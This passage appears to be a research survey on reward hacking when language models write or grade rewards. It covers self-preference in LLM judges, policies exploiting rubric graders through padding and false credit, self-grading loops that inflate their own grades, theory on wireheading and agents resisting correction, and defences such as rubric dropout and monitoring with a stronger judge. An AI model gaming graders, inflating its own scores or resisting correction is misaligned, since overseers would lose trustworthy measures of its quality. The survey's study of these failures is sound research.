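The system closest to a closed loop uses one language model to write rewards for another. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, write reward programs for mathematics. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model that wrote none of the rewards. They gave Kimi K2 the results of each program but never updated its weights.

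Kimi K2 wrote ten reward programs in each of five rounds. The researchers used each program to train a fresh copy of the Llama model for 500 steps of GRPO, tested the model on GSM8K and gave Kimi K2 the ranked results. Three fixed rewards also applied throughout training. Two checked the format of the answer, and the third compared the answer with the true solution, adding 3 points for an exact match and subtracting 1.5 for a wrong answer.

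The highest-ranked program counted the lines in the model's reasoning. It gave 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two and 1 for one, without checking whether the reasoning made sense. Alone, this reward would be very easy to game, but the fixed rewards limited the problem. With the same format score, a correct answer with one line of reasoning earned 4 points, while a wrong answer with three lines earned 1.5.

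| Rewards used in training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- |
| The three fixed rewards | 43.8% |
| Fixed rewards plus the line counter | 64.9% |
| Fixed rewards plus the best combination of five programs | 66.0% |
| Fixed rewards plus five programs chosen at random | 2.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the programs on the same 1,319 test questions used for the final results. This favours programs that happened to do well on those questions. Picking the best of 50 this way might add about three percentage points by luck, far less than the gain of about 22 points.

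It is less clear that the model became better at mathematics. Meta's model card reports that the Llama model scored 77.7% on GSM8K without this training, when given eight worked examples in the prompt. Ahmadi and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and counted answers in the wrong format as errors. The search may therefore have recovered ability that the model already had.

They argue that the random combination failed because it was not guided by the ranked search. But they made only one random draw, and it included the worst of the 50 programs, which had ruined training when used alone. This program and two others that failed badly imposed heavy penalties whether or not the answer was correct. The result shows that one bad reward can overwhelm several reasonable ones, but it is weak evidence about whether ranking helps. The average F1 score, which combines accuracy with how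 often the model gave a readable answer, rose only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last.

The researchers also checked whether the model had learned to pad its reasoning. The model wrote about six lines per answer, twice what it needed for full marks, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. They took this difference as evidence against simple padding, but a model that added the same filler to every answer could show it too. Comparing the model's reasoning before and after training would be a better test.

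## How self-made criteria are gamed

Anyone who reads a reward program that counts lines can see how to exploit it, but flaws are harder to spot when a language model does the grading. There is strong evidence that policies learn to exploit graders and rubrics. Researchers have also long suspected that models favour their own answers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared.

### What counts as self-preference

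*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answer above an equally good answer from another model. A judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better, because the judge is lenient towards every model, or because the question is hard and the judge is guessing.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) makes the best-known case that language models are biased towards their own outputs. When models compared news summaries, they favoured their own, even though human readers found the summaries about equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

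Early tests like this one did not check each vote against a known correct verdict. Later researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was known to be worse, so any vote for it was a mistake. But such a mistake isn't necessarily self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem probably can't grade answers to it well either, whoever wrote them.

### A control for hard questions

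Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. Then they replaced it with another model's answer to the same question, which was also worse than the reference, and measured again. The self-preference on question $x$ is the difference

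$$\Delta(x)=s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R)$$

Here $s_J(x,a,b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ picks answer $a$ over $b$, and $o_J$, $o_K$ and $o_R$ are the answers from the judge, the other model and the reference. If the judge is only guessing, it picks both bad answers about equally often, so the difference is near zero.

The researchers reran experiments from four earlier studies this way. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the rerun news-summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, and chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

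The average hides an important pattern, because it lets negative results cancel positive ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, self-preference in the Qwen2.5 models grew steadily with size:

| Qwen2.5 model | Votes for its own wrong answer | Self-preference after the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
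| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Without the control, the 3B model looks nearly as biased as the 72B model. Adding it removes most of the 3B model's apparent bias but leaves about a third of the 72B model's. Asking the judges to reason before voting did not reliably reduce the bias.

### Self-preference in rubric grading

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers even when they only decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. They tested twelve models on criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a unit test. For each judge, they measured how often it wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated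 models.

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 30% of everyone else's is lenient but doesn't favor its own outputs, and the ratio of the two rates is 1. If it wrongly passed only 10% of everyone else's failures, the ratio would be 3.

On code, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. That figure is so high partly because GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts overall and therefore rarely passed other models' failures. On the instruction-following test, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

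The results were more mixed on HealthBench, where a majority vote of five judges served as the ground truth. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 because it graded its own outputs more harshly than those of other models. GPT-5's leniency toward its own outputs gave it a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, which could change its place in a ranking of top models.

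Pombal and colleagues also checked whether strong models' failures are just harder to grade. They grouped the coding answers by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them, then recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio dropped from 6.0 to 1.1 among the hardest answers. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect here too, but not all of GPT-5's.

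The two designs control for difficulty differently. Roytburg and colleagues compare two bad answers to the same question, while Pombal and colleagues compare average error rates on different sets of failures. Sorting by difficulty narrows this gap, but it uses the difficulty for a typical judge. A model that misread a problem when writing its code may misread it again when grading, even if the problem is easy for other judges, and this would raise its ratio without any favouritism.

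The two studies also tested different models. Most of those in the first study date from 2024, while the second includes newer and stronger ones. Both findings can be true if most models show little self-preference and a few strong ones show a lot.

### When a biased judge supplies the training data

In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes all the candidates, so a bonus it gives to everything it writes cancels out when training compares the candidates. Self-preference matters more when the model's answers compete with someone else's, such as a human reference or a stronger model's answer. A biased judge would then teach the model to keep its own habits instead of copying better answers.

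Some forms of the bias don't cancel out even within the loop. A judge that favours answers typical of its own writing sharpens the model, as a confidence reward does. If the judge wrongly passes an answer on a criterion, that answer gets the same credit as one that meets it, so training no longer pushes the policy to meet that criterion. The effect on training is the same whether the judge passed the answer because it recognised its own style or because it repeated its own mistake.

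Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking happen sooner, but they did not train a policy to test this. They found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't say

Graders also make mistakes that don't depend on who wrote the answer, and policies learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the policy's answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were never used as rewards. Since only the grader differed, any gap between the panel's scores and the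 training scores had to come from the grading.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader newly credited criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members rejected it, and let $w_k$ be its weight. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was wrong, according to the panel. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The 14B and 32B policies behaved much like the 7B one when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

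The rate can rise because false credits multiply or because real improvements run out, and both seem to have happened. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps, then fell to 27.7%, still above its starting score. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. The graders often gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement, when they inferred a claim the answer never made, or when the answer merely mentioned something on the same topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

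Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that some graders often credit answers that don't meet the rubric's criterion. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines vary by region, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

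Undeserved credit from the grader can reverse the training update for an answer. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The fourth answer is below the average of 0.4, so GRPO makes it less likely. If the grader wrongly gives that answer another 0.2, it scores 0.5 against a new average of 0.45, and GRPO makes it more likely.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect grader can only apply its rubric, which may leave out things that matter. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

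The panel's ratings without the rubric, out of 7, show where the trained policy got worse:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As a result, the policy included more in its answers, which became nearly three times as long and made more false claims.

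The judges without rubrics weren't entirely neutral, because the researchers had instructed them to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the trained policy, so the size of the reversal probably depends on it. The reversal was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and penalties had 22.5% of the weight, with the trained policy's overall rating only 0.24 points below the original's.

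### Adding points together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the reversal. Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points on easier criteria. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

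After Qwen3-4B was trained on such a reward, its score for covering the HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from physicians, which test whether the answer handles the case appropriately, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

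The proposed remedy, *ProRubric*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Leaving the failures aside, if $q_i$ is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

$$\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

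Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets two of them with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Getting better at the third then raises the expected reward only $3\times0.5\times0.2=0.3$ times as much as it would under a sum, so the policy gains little from an easy criterion until it can also meet the others.

The researchers also tried other changes to the reward:

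| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added together | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added together, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so length isn't the main cause. One overall score did as well as ProRubric, which fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that a single rating worked better than adding up fixed weights. But in science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

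None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. Fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics worked much better. The resulting model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and covered the rubrics about as well as ProRubric did, although it got worse at medical and science exams. Rubric training was arguably the wrong choice for this task.

This explanation is compatible with the one by Mahmoud and colleagues. Padding can make up for a missed decision only if nothing penalises it, and it raises the score most when easy criteria have most of the weight. The problem isn't universal, since training on a sum of criteria improved appropriateness in creative and other writing by 16 points.

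### Watching with a stronger judge

Developers can look for gaming during training by having a second judge grade the same answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), using questions from a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, was the second judge. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

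During Qwen3-8B's training on medical questions, Sonnet's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the policy was exploiting GPT-4o-mini. A gap alone would be weak evidence, because one judge may simply be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

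The method is less reliable if the stronger judge's errors change along with the answers. It will understate gaming if the stronger judge shares the training judge's weaknesses, and overstate it if the stronger judge gives lower scores only because of the policy's new style. It also misses gaps in the rubric, since both judges apply the same criteria.

The second judge isn't always clearly better, either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their models' verdicts with those of medical experts using macro-F1, which weights passed and failed criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members. When GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the panel during training, the panel may well have been wrong, even though its members had to be unanimous.

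Judges without a rubric can disagree even more. In science, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the rubric-trained one in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. Someone who used only one of these judges could have reached a confident but wrong conclusion.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it found those answers without the rubric:

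$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. This number is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end and never signalled when to stop.

### Making criteria harder to exploit

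Rubric Dropout, the method the paper is named after, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways loses little of its score.

The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8B policy, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

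| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, versus 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a second judge or some other signal. Dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly harmful overall.

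Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the results further. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most left the medical policy with a late score of 27.0, worse than no intervention. These criteria carry the most training signal, but they may also be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

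Another approach is to look for loopholes before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model attack its own rubrics. In each round, the model writes a bad answer designed to get full marks, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is serious. The model then revises the rubric and keeps the change only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. The revised rubric also checks where Paris is.

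The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy over nine test sets was:

| How the model produced the rubric | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote it directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised it after describing possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised it after writing answers with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Best earlier method of refining rubrics | 74.0% |
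| Attacked and repaired it | 77.1% |

Asking the model to criticise its rubric helped only a little. The larger gain came from making it write a bad answer that passed the rubric. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. On AlpacaEval 2, a 3B policy trained on them had a length-controlled win rate of 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for one trained on the directly written rubrics and 22.8% for the best alternative. This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers did not track the policies with a stronger judge during training. The same model served as attacker, judge and repairer, so a false claim that it does not recognize as false would survive every round.

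MetaRubric changes both the grading and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest counts:

$$\rho=\min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\,u_{\text{content}},\,u_{\text{support}})$$

A judge that detects the missing content might give scores of 0.9 for satisfaction, then 0.1 and 0.8, for a credit of 0.1. Between training stages, the method also clarifies criteria that the policy has exposed as vague and gives more weight to those the policy often fails. On most tasks, a small separate model must also be able to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

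On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, MetaRubric scored between 6.0 and 20.4 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But other training algorithms without these safeguards came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so better grading explains at most a small part of the gain. On HealthBench-Hard, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

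### Gaming without training

A model can exploit a judge's scores without being trained on them. Pan, He and colleagues showed this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), where one language model revised essays and another copy of it gave feedback and ratings. Over repeated revisions, with no change to the model's weights, the judge's ratings rose while human ratings stagnated or fell. The severity of the reward hacking depended on model size and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared.

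When the same model writes and judges an essay, each revision moves the essay towards the judge's stated preferences, including those specific to that model. The writer shares these preferences, so it is unlikely to correct for them.

### Whether gaming requires intent

Most of these examples of reward gaming can be explained without assuming that the model is trying to fool the grader, though some models might be. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy received only the user's question during training, not the rubric or the grader's explanations. GRPO made high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well.

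If a grading error gives padded answers slightly more reward than direct ones, padded answers tend to become more common during training, much as the majority answer takes over when rewards are based on majority vote. This can happen even if the policy has no concept of a grader, as long as it produces some padded answers at the start.

The same kind of selection can produce the increasingly long answers in the self-rewarding loop, the model that answered 0 to every question, and the judge that became more generous because its meta-judge chose higher scores. The simulated robot that threw its package instead of pushing it is probably the clearest case, because its controller had learned only how to move and could not represent what people had asked for, let alone plan to get around it.

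A grader that rewards the wrong thing needs fixing whether the model exploits it deliberately or blind selection favors outputs that score well. Both cases look the same from outside, since the score rises without any rise in quality. This section therefore calls both "gaming", although the word can imply intent.

A model's intent would still affect which defences work. Selection can reinforce only what a policy produces, so rewarding an exploit less often, as Rubric Dropout does, should slow its spread. A model that had access to the criteria and aimed for a high score could work out an exploit before receiving any reward for it, as the attacker in *Rubric Armor* does on request. The essay experiment lies between these cases, because the writer saw the judge's feedback and tried to satisfy the judge, but nobody had asked it to mislead. A policy that writes its own rubrics can also predict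 what kind of criteria it will face, so randomly dropping criteria may work less well for it than for policies that never saw their rubrics.

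## Can a system be bound by a standard it can change?

Most of the graders that policies learned to exploit stayed the same throughout training. When a model grades its own answers, each update can change the grader as well. That suggests a more general argument against trusting the score:

1. The score depends on the parameters that training changes.
2. Training favours whatever raises the score.
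3. The score can rise because the answers get better or because the standard gets laxer.
4. Nothing inside the loop tells these two causes apart.
5. So a rising score is no evidence of improvement.

The first premise is true whenever the judge and the policy share weights, but false when the judge is a frozen copy. The second is false for the best-known loop, and the fourth is only partly true. Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong.

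### What an update rewards

Let $S(\theta,\varphi)$ be the average score that a judge with parameters $\varphi$ gives to the answers of a policy with parameters $\theta$. In a self-rewarding loop the two are the same model, so the score is $S(\theta,\theta)$, and a change in $\theta$ affects it in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, S(\theta,\theta)=\underbrace{\partial_1 S}_{\text{through the answers}}+\underbrace{\partial_2 S}_{\text{through the judge}}$$

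If training optimized both a model's answers and its grading for a higher score, the model would learn to grade generously as readily as it learned to answer better. The training loop used by Yuan and colleagues optimizes only the answers. The model scores all the answers before the update starts and never trains on its own written verdicts, so no update rewards it for grading generously.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built a loop in which the second premise holds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer a question and then grade the answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward, and the update reinforced the text of both the answer and the grade. Always giving a grade of 1 then earns the maximum reward, which honest grading can match only if every answer is perfect.

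When Llama's grades for its own one-sentence news summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they served as the reward and by 0.55 when training ignored them. Accuracy was measured by counting words shared with a reference summary, which gives many good summaries low scores. This overstates both gaps, so the difference between the conditions is more informative. Inflation was much smaller for classifying film reviews (about 0.20), and Mistral still reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

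The loop with a meta-judge lies between these cases. It trained the judge's text, but it rewarded the judgments the meta-judge preferred, which turned out to be the generous ones.

### Side effects on the judge

Training on answers alone can still change a judge that shares the policy's weights. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, worked out the effect of a single small step. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers and $g_J$ the gradient of a loss that measures the judge's errors. A step of size $\eta$ changes the judge's loss by approximately

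$$-\eta\,\langle g_J,\,g_A\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, better answers bring better judging, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, but if they point in opposing directions, the judge gets worse. Wrong verdicts can turn the gradients against each other, and the worse judge then gives more wrong verdicts in the next round. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that this leads to collapse over many rounds, but they tested whether it does.

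In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, using GPT-5 as the reference for good answers and correct verdicts. They reversed some of the model's verdicts to make them less accurate, and compared the usual loop, in which the judge is updated, with one that kept the judge frozen. Both loops shared the first update, so any later difference came from updating the judge.

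| Verdicts that matched GPT-5's at the start | Further fall in answer quality, judge updated | Further fall, judge frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

The same model improved from 89.9% good answers to 92.2% with its original verdicts, 84.8% of which matched GPT-5's. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, whose verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, collapsed without any interference, from 88.6% good answers to 45.4% in three rounds. Zhu and colleagues then weakened the part of each update that would have changed the model's verdicts on 16 test answers. The model finished at 84.4%, still worse than with no training, but the much smaller drop is strong evidence that changes to the judge caused most of the damage.

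So the argument needs only a weaker second premise, that training can change the standard whether or not it rewards the change.

### Telling the causes apart

The third premise leaves out gaming, which needs no change in the standard. The fourth overlooks the test for drift, which needs only a saved copy of the old judge. With that copy, a developer can split the rise in the score into two parts:

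$$r_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})-r_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{old}})=\big[r_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}})-r_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{old}})\big]+\big[r_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})-r_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}})\big]$$

Suppose the old judge scores the old answers 3.0 and the new answers 3.2, while the new judge scores the new answers 4.0. The score rises by one point, with 0.2 coming from the change in answers and 0.8 from the change in judge.

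The 0.2 may be real improvement or gaming. The 0.8 may mean that the new judge is more lenient, or that it recognises merits the old one missed, which is what a self-rewarding loop is meant to achieve. The loop can detect that its standard has changed, but not whether the new standard is better.

Even so, a rising score can still be evidence of improvement. Suppose the score rises in 90% of rounds that improve the answers and in 60% of rounds that don't. Someone who gave improvement a 50% chance should raise that to 60% after seeing a rise. A rise is no evidence only if it is equally likely in both cases. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes a case like this from 2026, with an agent's claims about its own work in place of a score. The agent claimed that every one of its 54 changes would raise conversion, the share of visitors who take a desired action, so its claims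 carried no information about which changes would work. An outside measure found no gain, or a loss, in 56% of the changes.

### Agents that can change their goals

Theorists asked a similar question about idealised agents before language models could judge anything. In the model that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, used, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next *utility function*, which assigns a value to each course of events. Let $u_t$ be the utility function at time $t$, $h_k$ the history up to time $k$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. They compared three kinds of agent:

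| Agent | What it maximises | How it predicts its later actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)$ | Assumes its present policy continues |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$ | Assumes its present policy continues |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$ | Takes into account how the change will affect them |

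A hedonistic agent values the future by the goals it will have then, while the other two use the goals they have now. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good play is worth 0.6 per move and that an agent with no reason to play well would earn 0.1 per move by the original standard. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, earning the same amount on every move is worth 10 times that amount in total.

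| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The theorems generalise this pattern. A hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that is always 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that also act optimally by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues dropped.

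The result for realistic agents is close to a tautology, as the paper acknowledges, but it shows that a system can be bound by a standard it can change. Although a realistic agent can rewrite its goals at any step, its current goals still bind it because it judges every change by them.

This protection has drawbacks. If the original utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction, and if its designers want it to keep learning what they value, it has a reason to stop. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. *The Veto Variable* summarises later research, which found that two designs remove the incentive for such tampering. One scores the future by the present reward function, and the other uses a counterfactual evaluation, which the agent can't influence.

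The assumption of perfect rationality matters too. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless once an agent's rationality is limited. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* adds that a change can raise an agent's present utility, for instance by fitting its data better, yet destroy the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably from further data.

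### Which loop resembles which agent

The self-grading loop of Africa and Ting resembles the hedonistic agent, because its reward is whatever grade the model gives after it has changed. The plain self-rewarding loop is closer to the ignorant agent. It trains the answers by the current standard without accounting for how the update will change that standard, so the main risk is accidental damage, as in the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B.

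A meta-judge brings the loop slightly closer to the realistic agent, because the present model helps select the next standard. But the meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* evaluated only written judgments. Unless the judge were frozen, a realistic agent would consider what answers a policy trained under the new judge would give, and whether they were good by the old standard.

The likeness is limited in every case because these agents plan and the training algorithms don't. The hedonistic chess player uses the bug because it foresees the reward, while training reinforced the high grades that Africa and Ting's models gave. The theorems also treat the utility function as a separate part that an agent can replace or leave alone, whereas a language model's standard is spread through the same weights that produce its answers.

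### Checking each change before accepting it

A developer could imitate the realistic agent by adding a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else.

The proof constructs, for any given gate, a program that the gate misjudges. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and an improvement is one that outputs 1. The proposed program runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better or rejects an improvement. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal.

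This is a worst-case result about proposals that can check the gate's output and do the opposite. It doesn't rule out a useful gate that sometimes rejects good updates, since a gate can always avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting every update.

Another of the paper's results is more relevant to training loops. A gate that uses a test of limited length on a finite list of proposals can find every update that improves the test score. But Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, an update might do better within the test's time limit and worse after it. So even if each judge had to approve its successor, the standard could get worse at every step. The construction proves this is possible, but not that it is common.

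### Learning from a corrupted reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal may be false in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Let $\dot R(s)$ be the true reward in state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ the reward the robot observes there. A state is corrupt if the two can differ.

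Their first theorem concerns *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the truth from the start. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. This is because every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward $\dot R(s)$ becomes $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both. The agent therefore loses in one world whatever true reward it gains in the other. In the earlier example, the robot can't tell from its observed rewards whether the shower or the kitchen is corrupt.

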